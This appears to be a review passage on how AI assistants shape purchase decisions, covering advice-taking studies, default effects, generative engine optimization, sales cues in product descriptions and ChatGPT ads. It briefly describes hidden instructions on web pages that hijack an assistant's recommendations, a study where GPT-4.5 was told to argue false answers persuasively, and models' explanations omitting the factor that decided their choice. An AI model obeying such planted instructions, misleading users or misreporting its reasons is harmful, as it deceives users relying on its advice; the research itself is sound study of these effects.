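Users can ask about criteria that an assistant leaves out. If an answer compares phone plans on price and data, the user can ask about coverage, and the assistant can add it to the comparison. Assistants do respond to such requests. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), models picked one of five products, first as the best in general and then as the best for a particular user whose request they could read. With the request, the share of cases in which GPT-5 picked the product that the benchmark counts as right for that user rose from 5% to 59% for cars and from 16% to 54% for laptops. These figures are better evidence of whether models react to a request than of how well they understand it. A simple rule that ignored the request picked the right car 86% of the time, so the test contains clues unrelated to the user's needs.

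Users can ask about a criterion the assistant left out only if they know it is missing, just as with an omitted phone plan. A user who has never lost signal at home has no particular reason to think of coverage.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested whether people can say what they want. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer straight away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. None answered all ten questions unaided. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

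The study is small, and some participants may have asked for examples out of curiosity. But the researchers had already named the features, so participants had an easier task than a user who has to ask for other criteria. Saracay and colleagues distinguish features that people can judge at once, such as price, from those they recognise only when they see an example and those that take technical knowledge to judge. A phone plan has all three kinds. Most people know their budget, but they may need to try an app before they know whether it annoys them, and few know what happens to their data speed when the network is busy.

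The researchers then simulated conversations in which an assistant talks to an artificial user for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The artificial user starts out knowing only a few of their own preferences and learns others when the assistant asks a suitable question, shows an example or explains a feature. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the full list of preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the user work them out, the user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Without the full list, none of the five models passed 56% for clothes, films or books.

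Simulated users follow fixed rules, whereas real shoppers can look things up or ask a friend. The simulation also counts only one item as right, when several might have pleased a real person. Clarifying questions are only a partial solution, since GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine and still did poorly. In some conversations the right item was among the five recommendations, but the user had never learned about the feature that set it apart and picked another.

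## A single recommendation and the pull of defaults

Someone who doesn't know which features of a phone plan matter can still choose one by taking whichever plan the assistant calls the best overall. Psychologists were studying how far people follow advice long before anyone could ask a chatbot for it. They usually record a person's opinion before giving the advice, so they can measure how much the advice changes it.

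### Weight on advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used the method with dates of historical events. In his sample question, about the year the Suez Canal opened, the participant's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The weight on advice is

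(final − first) / (advice − first).

A participant who settles on 1885 has a weight of (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 20/75 = 0.27. The weight is 0 for someone who sticks with 1905 and 1 for someone who switches to 1830.

The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27. Thirty students answered 15 questions each and earned a bonus for accurate final estimates, but 28 of them gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Giving it more weight would have made their estimates more accurate. The canal opened in 1869, so 1885 is 16 years out, while the midpoint between 1905 and 1830 is less than two years out. The errors cancel because one estimate is too late and the other too early. Independent people's errors offset each other often enough that the average of two equally good estimates usually beats relying mostly on one of them. The advisers were students like the participants,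 so equal weights would have been sensible.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this underuse of advice egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. In his studies, people gave advice less weight when they knew more about the subject or when their first estimate was far from the advice.

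Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Age, gender and culture made no difference. A user who thinks of an AI assistant as an expert should therefore move close to 48% of the way.

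A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it completely and the rest ignoring it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 such studies. They found that compromise was the most common response and complete adoption was fairly rare, with large differences between studies.

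A person has to choose one phone plan and can't move 30% of the way from Plan B to Plan A. Each person's weight on the recommendation is therefore either 0 or 1, and the average weight is the share of people who switch to the recommended plan among those who would have picked another.

### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments on advice from machines have produced two findings that seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical forecasting model at work were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had watched it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw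 a suggested figure and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the suggestion if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

One difference is that Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make errors, while Logg's had seen only a label and a number. People may assume that a machine is very accurate until they see it fail. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a similar imbalance with human advisers, who lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

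Another explanation is the type of task. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers behind a 2025 meta-analysis, says people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition fails, they are averse to it. According to MIT Sloan, more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants fit this rule. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. Choosing a phone plan is less clear, because comparing prices is routine but the right plan depends on the user's habits.

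Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it.

These meta-analyses are a weak guide to people who already use an assistant, because anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has shown at least some willingness to take advice from a machine. Chat may also reduce aversion by letting people change the answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A user who tells the assistant that Plan A is too expensive and gets a new suggestion has a similar kind of control.

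### How often people adopt an assistant's answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people deal with the same assistant several times. American undergraduates answered 30 puzzles in physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. On the first four, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's initial answer.

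Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth puzzle was one the student had felt unsure about, and the model was right about half the time. The third experiment used a puzzle that the student had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, and the model was always wrong. Some students in that experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer to the fifth puzzle.

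| Fifth puzzle and form of advice | Told correct answers? | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student confident and right, hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
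| Student confident and right, hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who never learned the correct answers were about as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the fourth row is in the wrong direction but not statistically significant. Trust started high and fell only when students saw that the model was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the model more as it proved reliable.

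Students' own confidence mattered as much as the model's record. Without feedback, about 90% adopted its answer when they were unsure, but fewer than half did when they were confident. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of the unsure students in the first experiment would have changed their minds anyway, so the 61% who followed a consistently wrong model is about 20 points above that baseline.

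Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons. If that is right, an adviser who gives reasons should have more influence. The third experiment is consistent with this, since 42% adopted the model's answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But the model always argued for a wrong answer, so hearing an adviser's reasons can make people give the advice more weight even when the reasons are bad.

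A fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers. Students trusted the model 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time.

These figures show how persuasive a model can be when it is told to win an argument. Ordinary assistants also make mistakes, but they haven't been told to defend a particular one. The participants were also students at one university, with little at stake. But a user choosing a phone plan is more like the unsure students than the confident ones, because people usually ask when they have no firm opinion.

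A study with real money found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each scale. Yet the differences in how much they planned to give were not statistically significant. The averages were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice.

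The null result doesn't rule out an effect of moderate size. The £4.60 gap between the model and no advice has a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. Still, there is no sign that high ratings led to influence, so surveys of trust in AI are a poor guide to how much an assistant steers people.

The content of the conversations probably explains part of the difference from the puzzle experiments. The researchers asked the model to advise on the decision and stay on topic, and gave it no side to argue. It endorsed the user's existing inclination in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The same model gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts when asked directly how to split the money, without a conversation. An assistant that adapts its recommendation to the user's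 view may do little to change the user's choice, though it can make the user more comfortable with that choice.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people also reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These reports don't show how many would have done the same without the advice. Measuring that requires a comparison group, like the people in the donation study who got no advice.

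### Reasonable deference and uncritical adoption

A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a problem. Most people should follow a pharmacist's advice on which two medicines not to combine, for example. Deference is reasonable if the evidence a person has indicates that the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. It should weaken when that evidence gets worse, whereas uncritical adoption stays the same whether the adviser is good or bad.

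The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows why the outcome alone can't settle which of the two has occurred. Students in the third row of the table who had a reliable model had seen it get four puzzles out of four right. They had also learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen the puzzles that way. A standard rule for estimating a success rate from a few trials, due to the mathematician Laplace, adds one success and one failure to the count. It puts the model's accuracy at 5/6 and the student's at 3/6. When the two disagree about a puzzle with two possible answers, the odds that the model is right are

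(5/6 × 3/6) / (1/6 × 3/6) = 5 to 1.

On that evidence, the 67% who switched behaved sensibly, although they all gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. For students whose model had been wrong four times, the same calculation gives odds of 1 to 5. The 21% who still switched are more likely to have adopted the model's answer uncritically, unless its argument about that puzzle gave them a good reason to switch.

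The students without feedback are harder to classify. They adopted the wrong answer at similar rates whatever the model's record, but they had no direct way of knowing that record. If they believed from experience that chatbots usually get school physics right, they had grounds for deferring to this one, even though the experimenters had made that belief false.

People can sometimes judge an argument on its merits. On the first puzzle, before the model had a track record, students in the first two experiments adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They had felt confident about these puzzles. On the final puzzles, where they felt unsure, the model was no less persuasive when it argued for a false answer. *Tailored to you* also cites a study by Landes and colleagues (2026), in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

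An experiment can distinguish reasonable deference from uncritical adoption only if it randomly varies whether the advice is good or bad and has some measure of which option is best for the participant. The donation study has no right answer. In the Princeton ebook experiment, the sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so readers who took the chatbot's suggestion made no identifiable mistake.

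Some phone plans are better than others for a given user, but feedback comes slowly and covers only the plan the user chose.

### Choosing between recommendation algorithms

If people can't easily correct a bad recommender, they might at least choose a better one. This idea comes up in debates about regulating large platforms, which usually offer a single recommendation system that users can't replace. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people could choose well between recommenders.

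The options were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk, which two algorithms then used to select and order ten lotteries for that person. One ranked lotteries by their value to the participant. The other, the "platform" algorithm, subtracted the expected cost of the payout from this value, so it favoured lotteries that the participant would like and the platform could provide cheaply. The 284 participants included in the analysis made ten choices with each algorithm. They saw the algorithms labelled only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", so they had to learn the difference from the lists.

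Participants took the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the first algorithm and 21.3% with the platform one. Despite this adaptation, the platform algorithm reduced the expected value of the lotteries they chose by about 70 cents per round, out of about $6. Participants may have adapted without distrusting the algorithm, since every lottery's odds were on the screen and they could see that the top one was unattractive and read further down. An assistant's answer seldom gives enough detail for users to do the same.

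Schleef then gave each participant a dollar to spend on improving their chance of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. The chance started at 50% and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, people spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, which would raise the chance of getting it to 57%. The amount they spent was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm. Schleef concludes that offering a choice between algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

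The payment result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the last ten rounds counted towards the bonus, so a participant who spent the whole dollar would gain about 35 cents (half of 70) in expected winnings. The best policy for everyone was to pay nothing, so a careful participant's payment wouldn't have reflected the algorithm's value. Many paid anyway, which suggests they acted on a rough sense that one list was better than the other rather than on a calculation.

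### The default effect

Participants in all these experiments had to give an answer or pick an option. A default applies when people do neither, and they end up with it far more often than they would if they had to ask for it.

The best-known example is organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% who stayed donors when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had no default, 79% chose to donate. The steering effect between the two defaults is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 23 to 57 if the groups were equal in size.

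Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Only 12% of Germans had registered as donors, while almost everyone counted as a donor in Austria, which presumes consent unless a person objects. Actual donations differed much less, by about 16% in their estimate after adjusting for other differences between countries. Registration is only one step towards a transplant, and doctors in many countries still consult the family.

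Researchers have proposed three main causes:

- People read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. In experiments by Craig McKenzie and colleagues, published in 2006, people tended to set the default they themselves favoured, and others correctly inferred the preference from it.
- Staying with the default saves the effort of finding out about the alternatives and filling in a form.
- People treat the default as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss.

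Two phone plans illustrate the last cause. Plan A costs £15 a month and includes 50 GB of data, and Plan B costs £12 and includes 40 GB. Suppose a user values the extra 10 GB at £2 a month, so Plan B is better by £1. If losses feel twice as large as gains, a user who already has Plan A sees switching as a gain of £3 and a loss that feels like £4, so they keep Plan A. A user who already has Plan B sees a gain of £2 and a loss that feels like £6, so they keep Plan B. The two users have the same tastes but keep different plans because they started with different ones.

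Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 default experiments with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was *d* = 0.68, enough to raise the share choosing an option from 30% to about 60%. Several experiments found no significant effect and two found a negative one. Defaults worked better when they acted as a recommendation or seemed to be the status quo, and had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones. Selective publication inflates results in this kind of literature, so the true average is probably lower.

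### How far a "best overall" pick is a default

If an assistant calls Plan A the best overall, a user who does nothing still gets no new plan, so the recommendation isn't a default in the strict sense. Plan A would become a default if an agent bought it without asking the user again.

An assistant openly makes the recommendation that a default only implies. If Jachimowicz and colleagues are right about what makes defaults effective, this part of the effect should carry over well. The user may also know more about the source of the recommendation than someone looking at a pre-ticked box, and can discount the advice if they have reason to.

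A single recommendation saves some of the effort that a default saves. Signing up for Plan A takes a few minutes, as it would for any other plan, but the user can skip comparing the plans because the assistant has already done so, or appears to have. Suppose checking the other nine takes half an hour and has a one-in-four chance of turning up an equally good plan that costs £2 a month less for a year. The expected saving is 0.25 × £24 = £6, and many people would reasonably not bother. If the possible saving were £5 a month over two years, the expected saving would be 0.25 × £120 = £30, and the check would be worth it for most. The user has to guess these figures, and an answer that sounds certain makes the chance of finding a better plan seem smaller.

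The sense of ownership carries over least, because the user doesn't have Plan A yet. But an assistant can make Plan A the point of comparison if it describes every other plan by how it differs from Plan A. A user who reads that Plan B "saves £3 but gives up 10 GB" may count the 10 GB as a loss, as if they already had Plan A.

The combined pull of a recommendation and a default remains unmeasured for ordinary assistant answers. A direct test would give one group of users a plain list of plans, a second group the same list with one plan marked as the best overall, and a third group a sign-up form with that plan already selected. Choosing the marked plan at random would separate the effect of the label from the plan's merits.

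The distinction also fades once the user signs up, because a phone contract that continues until the customer cancels is a true default.

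## How sellers and publishers shape their place in AI answers

The phone company behind Plan A wants an assistant to call its plan the best overall. The company can edit the web pages and product listings that the assistant reads, though not the answer itself. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing such text so that AI answers mention or favour it. GEO differs from paid placement, in which the company pays the assistant's operator.

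### From a question to a cited answer

An assistant connected to the web builds an answer in several steps, and outsiders have some influence over each.

| Step | What happens | What the phone company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The assistant either looks on the web or answers from what the model learned in training | Get enough people to write about Plan A that it turns up in training text |
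| Query | A model turns the user's question into one or more search queries | Cover the questions people actually ask about phone plans |
| Retrieval | A search engine returns pages that match | Make its pages easy to index and earn links from other sites |
| Selection | The system ranks the pages or passages and gives the top few to the model | Answer the question directly, in a passage that makes sense by itself |
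| Synthesis | The model writes one answer from those passages | Change the wording, or add figures, quotations and sales claims |
| Citation | The model attaches links to particular sentences | Offer specific claims that need a source |

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies of GEO and broke the chance of a citation into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved).

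Suppose the assistant searches the web for half of all questions about phone plans, the search returns Plan A's page one time in ten, and the answer then cites it in 40% of cases. The page appears in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2% of answers. An edit that raises the citation rate from 40% to 56% would bring the total to 2.8%, while doubling the chance of retrieval would bring it to 4%. The search rate can also be low. In an audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT answered without searching 57.8% of the time.

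Most GEO experiments measure only the last factor, because they hand the model a fixed set of pages.

### The first GEO experiments

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They took the top five Google results for each query and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer from them with citations. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

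Their main measure of visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives earlier sentences more weight. A sentence in position *p* of an answer with *n* sentences has the weight e^(−*p*/*n*), and they scale the results so the five pages' shares add up to 100%. If an answer has four equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the shares are 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%. The weights assume that people read the start of an answer more closely, which Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test with readers. The gaze study of AI answers supports this assumption for long answers, but less clearly for short ones.

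An unedited page had an average share of 19.3% of the answer. Adding quotations from credible sources raised it to 27.2%, an increase of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick of repeating the words of the query, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. The researchers uploaded the pages to Perplexity as files, so that test also measured only how the engine used pages it already had.

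Marketers have since used these gains to promise 40% more visibility in ChatGPT. Martinez rejects this as a general claim because 40% was the best result on one measure, for a page already included in the model's input.

The edits also changed content. In one of the paper's examples, the model inserted a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots into a page that gave no figure. The 2023 experiment had no strong check on whether such additions were true, so part of the gain may come from material an honest publisher couldn't have added.

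### Newer models

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the nine edits on the same benchmark with two later models. The table shows the change in a page's position-adjusted share relative to leaving the page unedited.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023 paper) | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +10% | +12% |
| Add statistics | +31% | +15% | +11% |
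| Improve fluency | +28% | +9% | +6% |
| Cite sources | +27% | +8% | +6% |
| Add technical terms | +18% | +7% | −3% |
| Simplify the language | +14% | +10% | +6% |
| Use an authoritative tone | +10% | +5% | +4% |
| Use unusual words | +6% | +1% | −3% |
| Stuff with keywords | −8% | +2% | +7% |

Most gains shrank by more than half. The newer models may not be the only cause, because Sourirajan and colleagues also told the editing model not to invent quotations, sources or figures. If invented material accounted for part of the original gains, this instruction would remove that part whichever model wrote the answer. Quotations and statistics still rank near the top.

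*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured instead how many places earlier an answer cites a page after the page is edited. It covered shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a significant improvement, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best edit, putting a short summary before a shop product's description, moved the product up 0.36 places on average. Moving an unedited description to the top of the model's input moved the product up 2.77 places.

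The position-adjusted figures from 2023 rose for eight of the nine edits, so it is hard to accept Puerto and colleagues' argument that those figures already showed the edits failing to improve rank. A better explanation is that a page can get more words in an answer without being cited first.

Editing a page can even lower its chance of being cited. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes the search step. According to Martinez, editing only the main text of pages in that test made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to appear in the final answer. A possible reason is that text rewritten to suit the model that writes the answer matches users' queries less well.

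Evidence from shopping is mixed too. *E-GEO* (2025) tested fifteen hand-written rules for editing product listings, using 13,746 long shopping requests. Martinez reports that ten of the fifteen had no effect or a negative one. An automatically tuned editing instruction beat all fifteen, so the weak results for simple rules don't mean product text has no influence.

### When competitors edit too

Visibility shares add up to 100%, so five competing pages can't all gain. If one page adds statistics and the rest do nothing, its share rises from about 20% to 23% in the gpt-oss-120b results. If all five make the same edit and benefit equally, each stays at 20% despite the extra work.

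In experiments by Puerto and colleagues, the average gain from an edit fell steadily as more sellers adopted it, and was close to zero when all of them had. Sourirajan and colleagues rewrote up to four of a page's rivals. Averaged over the number of rivals rewritten, an unedited page's share fell from 20.0% to 18.0%. When four rivals were rewritten, whichever single edit a page used, its share was smaller than an unedited page's share when nobody edited. Publishers may feel they have to edit just to limit their losses.

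Sourirajan and colleagues also trained a small model to read all five pages and choose a combination of edits for one of them. This raised that page's share to 32.6%, and the advantage held up better when rival pages were edited too. But another model's rating of how faithful the text was to the original page fell from 8.29 to 4.90. The researchers reply, fairly, that the rating doesn't distinguish invented facts from true ones missing from the original page. But their method doesn't check facts either, which they leave to future work.

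### Sales claims in product descriptions

Shops have long used claims such as "best-seller" and "only a few left" to influence people. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested eleven such cues on five language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama. In each test, they gave the model a shuffled list of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books, with a cue in one product's description. They asked for suggestions and repeated the request 100 times.

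Claims of popularity led every model to recommend the coffee machines more often or list them higher. Claims of scarcity cut the recommendation rate by 13.5 to 22 percentage points, and claims of exclusivity cut it by 24 to 28 points. These figures average only the products with a statistically significant change, which inflates them, just as selective publication inflates the results of nudge experiments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popularity claim raised the rate by an average of 10.6 points for five of the ten machines. If the other five didn't change, the average over all ten is about 5 points.

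Filandrianos and colleagues then compared a real price cut with a claimed one. Halving a machine's price significantly changed its recommendation rate in 13 of 50 combinations of model and machine. Advertising a discount of about 26% without changing the price did so in 25. This result contrasts with the hotel audit, where price was one of the strongest influences. Price may have counted for less among the ten machines because they differed in many other ways.

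Even when the researchers told the models to consider only product features and ignore any bias, popularity claims still raised recommendation rates by 13 to 20 points. The instruction may have helped one model, Mistral Large 2, whose penalty for exclusivity shrank from 24 points to 6.

### The price of a sentence

How often a model picks a product is a poor way to compare strong cues, because two cues that both win nearly every time look equally strong. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measured how much more a product can cost before its cue stops working.

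Buecheler and colleagues showed a model two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to find the premium at which the model chose it only half the time. For example, if the model chose the product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 30% of the time at 18%, the 50% point would be a third of the way between those premiums, so the sentence would be worth 14% of the price. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, balancing which product came first and which had the added sentence.

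The table shows results for headphones.

| Sentence on one product | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
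| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked as scarce 95% of the time, but it stopped choosing that product when it cost slightly more. The last row is the clearest case of wording alone steering the choice, because both sentences state the same fact. GPT-4o's preference for the positive version is worth $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. The effect of expertise claims depends more on their content. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while an endorsement from suitable experts was worth 21.6%.

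A cue can strongly affect an assistant's choice and still get a low figure if the assistant is very sensitive to price. In a simple model of the choice, the figure is the appeal the cue adds divided by the appeal lost for each 1% increase in price. If a cue adds 2 units of appeal and each 1% increase takes away 1, the figure is 2%. If each 1% takes away only 0.1, the same cue's figure is 20%. When prices were equal, Claude Sonnet usually chose the headphones that experts recommended, so its 1.6% reflects how strongly it reacts to price.

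A small cue has the most influence when two products are nearly identical, as they were in this test, which used only six pairs in each category. Differences between real products may outweigh one sentence, and several of the models, including GPT-4o, are no longer current. Paying more for a best-seller isn't necessarily a mistake, since popularity can be a sign of quality, but the models had no way to check the best-seller claim.

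The measure is as useful to sellers as to auditors. When Buecheler and colleagues picked the best of nine cues for each pair of headphones and retested it, its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average for all nine. In an earlier simulation with shopping agents, rewriting product descriptions could also increase market share.

### Better pages, sales cues and hidden instructions

All of these techniques change the text that a model reads, but they don't affect users in the same way.

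A phone company can publish Plan A's coverage for each district, date the figures and link to the regulator's map. An assistant can then answer a question about rural coverage that it might otherwise have left unanswered. The company gains visibility, and the user gets information they can check. Martinez finds that publishing this kind of information is the best-supported advice in the literature, though much of the support comes from experiments in which the model had already been given the pages.

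Calling Plan A "the nation's favourite" gives no information about whether it suits the user. The claim may be true, and shops have always made such claims, but with an assistant, the wording can change the recommendation before the user has seen any plan. Instructions written for the model and hidden from human visitors to the page are an attempt to take control of the assistant, and researchers have shown that they can change recommendations in commercial systems.

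Martinez proposes four tests for honest editing. The facts and their qualifications must stay true, the evidence must be real, the page must inform readers without including instructions to the model, and the seller must disclose its interest and treat competitors fairly. The tests don't settle every case. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" passes the first three if it is true, but it still had a 22.3% advantage with GPT-4o over the same fact worded differently.

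### Who gains and who loses

GEO resembles search engine optimization, which has helped websites climb Google's rankings for decades. Search optimization also produces a race in which rivals copy each other's methods, and it still matters for assistant answers because the model can only use pages that the search finds. The main difference is that a search engine lists links, so users who click on one see the seller's own text and know who wrote it, while an assistant blends several sellers' texts into one answer in its own words.

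Aggarwal and colleagues hoped GEO would help small publishers. When they edited all five pages to cite more sources, the page ranked fifth by Google gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. The percentages exaggerate the change, since a page that goes from 8% of an answer to 17% has more than doubled its share. The fifth page was also already in Google's top five, which most small businesses never reach.

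The evidence is discouraging for small companies that start outside the search results. In a study of 112 startups that Martinez cites, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to buy. Editing a page does little for a company that the assistant never looks up. Even when the search finds a new company's page, that page may face the penalty for unknown brand names that Monaco and colleagues found.

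Large companies can also better afford to keep testing and rewriting, but there is little evidence that this brings even them more customers. Martinez discusses one website that had edited only some of its pages. Its total visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the unedited pages also grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for that growth, the researchers estimated a 1.8-fold gain, but they couldn't rule out chance when they compared it with periods without any edits.

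Users gain if competition makes pages clearer and more accurate, and lose if it fills them with doubtful figures. A citation lets users open the page, but they can't see what it looked like before it was edited or which sentence decided the recommendation. The cited page may not support the claim either. In a 2026 study of Google's AI summaries that Martinez cites, about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support.

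An assistant's explanation might reveal a cue's influence, for instance by saying that experts recommend Plan A, and the user could then discount the cue. Buecheler and colleagues let their models answer only "Left" or "Right", so their experiment can't show how often that would happen. In the hotel audit, the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the order of the cards, even when the order had decided the choice.

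## Advertising and sponsored recommendations

Publishers who practise GEO can only hope that an assistant picks up their text. The phone company behind Plan A has a more direct route, which is to pay the assistant's operator. A sponsored option is one that the operator earns a fee or commission for promoting. The payment can reach the user in three ways:

- **An ad beside the answer.** The model writes its answer without seeing the ad, and a separate box advertises Plan A.
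- **An ad in the model's input.** The model reads an ad for Plan A while it works on the answer, but nobody has told it to favour the plan.
- **A sponsor in the model's instructions.** The operator tells the model that Plan A earns it commission and asks the model to give that plan priority.

An ad shown beside the answer can steer the user only through the ad itself. If the assistant's input contains an ad or its instructions mention a sponsor, advertising can also affect which plans the answer includes, their order, their descriptions and the criteria for comparing them.

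### What the companies sell

OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the free plan or on Go, which costs $8 a month, see ads. The ads appear in a labelled box below the answer. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they are seeing it or, on the free plan, turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. OpenAI's main rule is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you".

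By 21 October 2026, OpenAI had extended ChatGPT ads to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. By August, the business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also announced a test of visual ads next to the images ChatGPT generates.

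OpenAI's help pages rule out ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, ads to accounts that seem to belong to under-18s, and all political advertising. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how a system can recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. There is some reason to worry, because the search-marketing company SE Ranking counted ads across 50,006 shopping prompts and judged one ad in seven to be off-topic (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). But some of those mismatches may come from advertisers who chose broad targets, and recognising a question about depression is a different task from matching an ad to a question about shoes.

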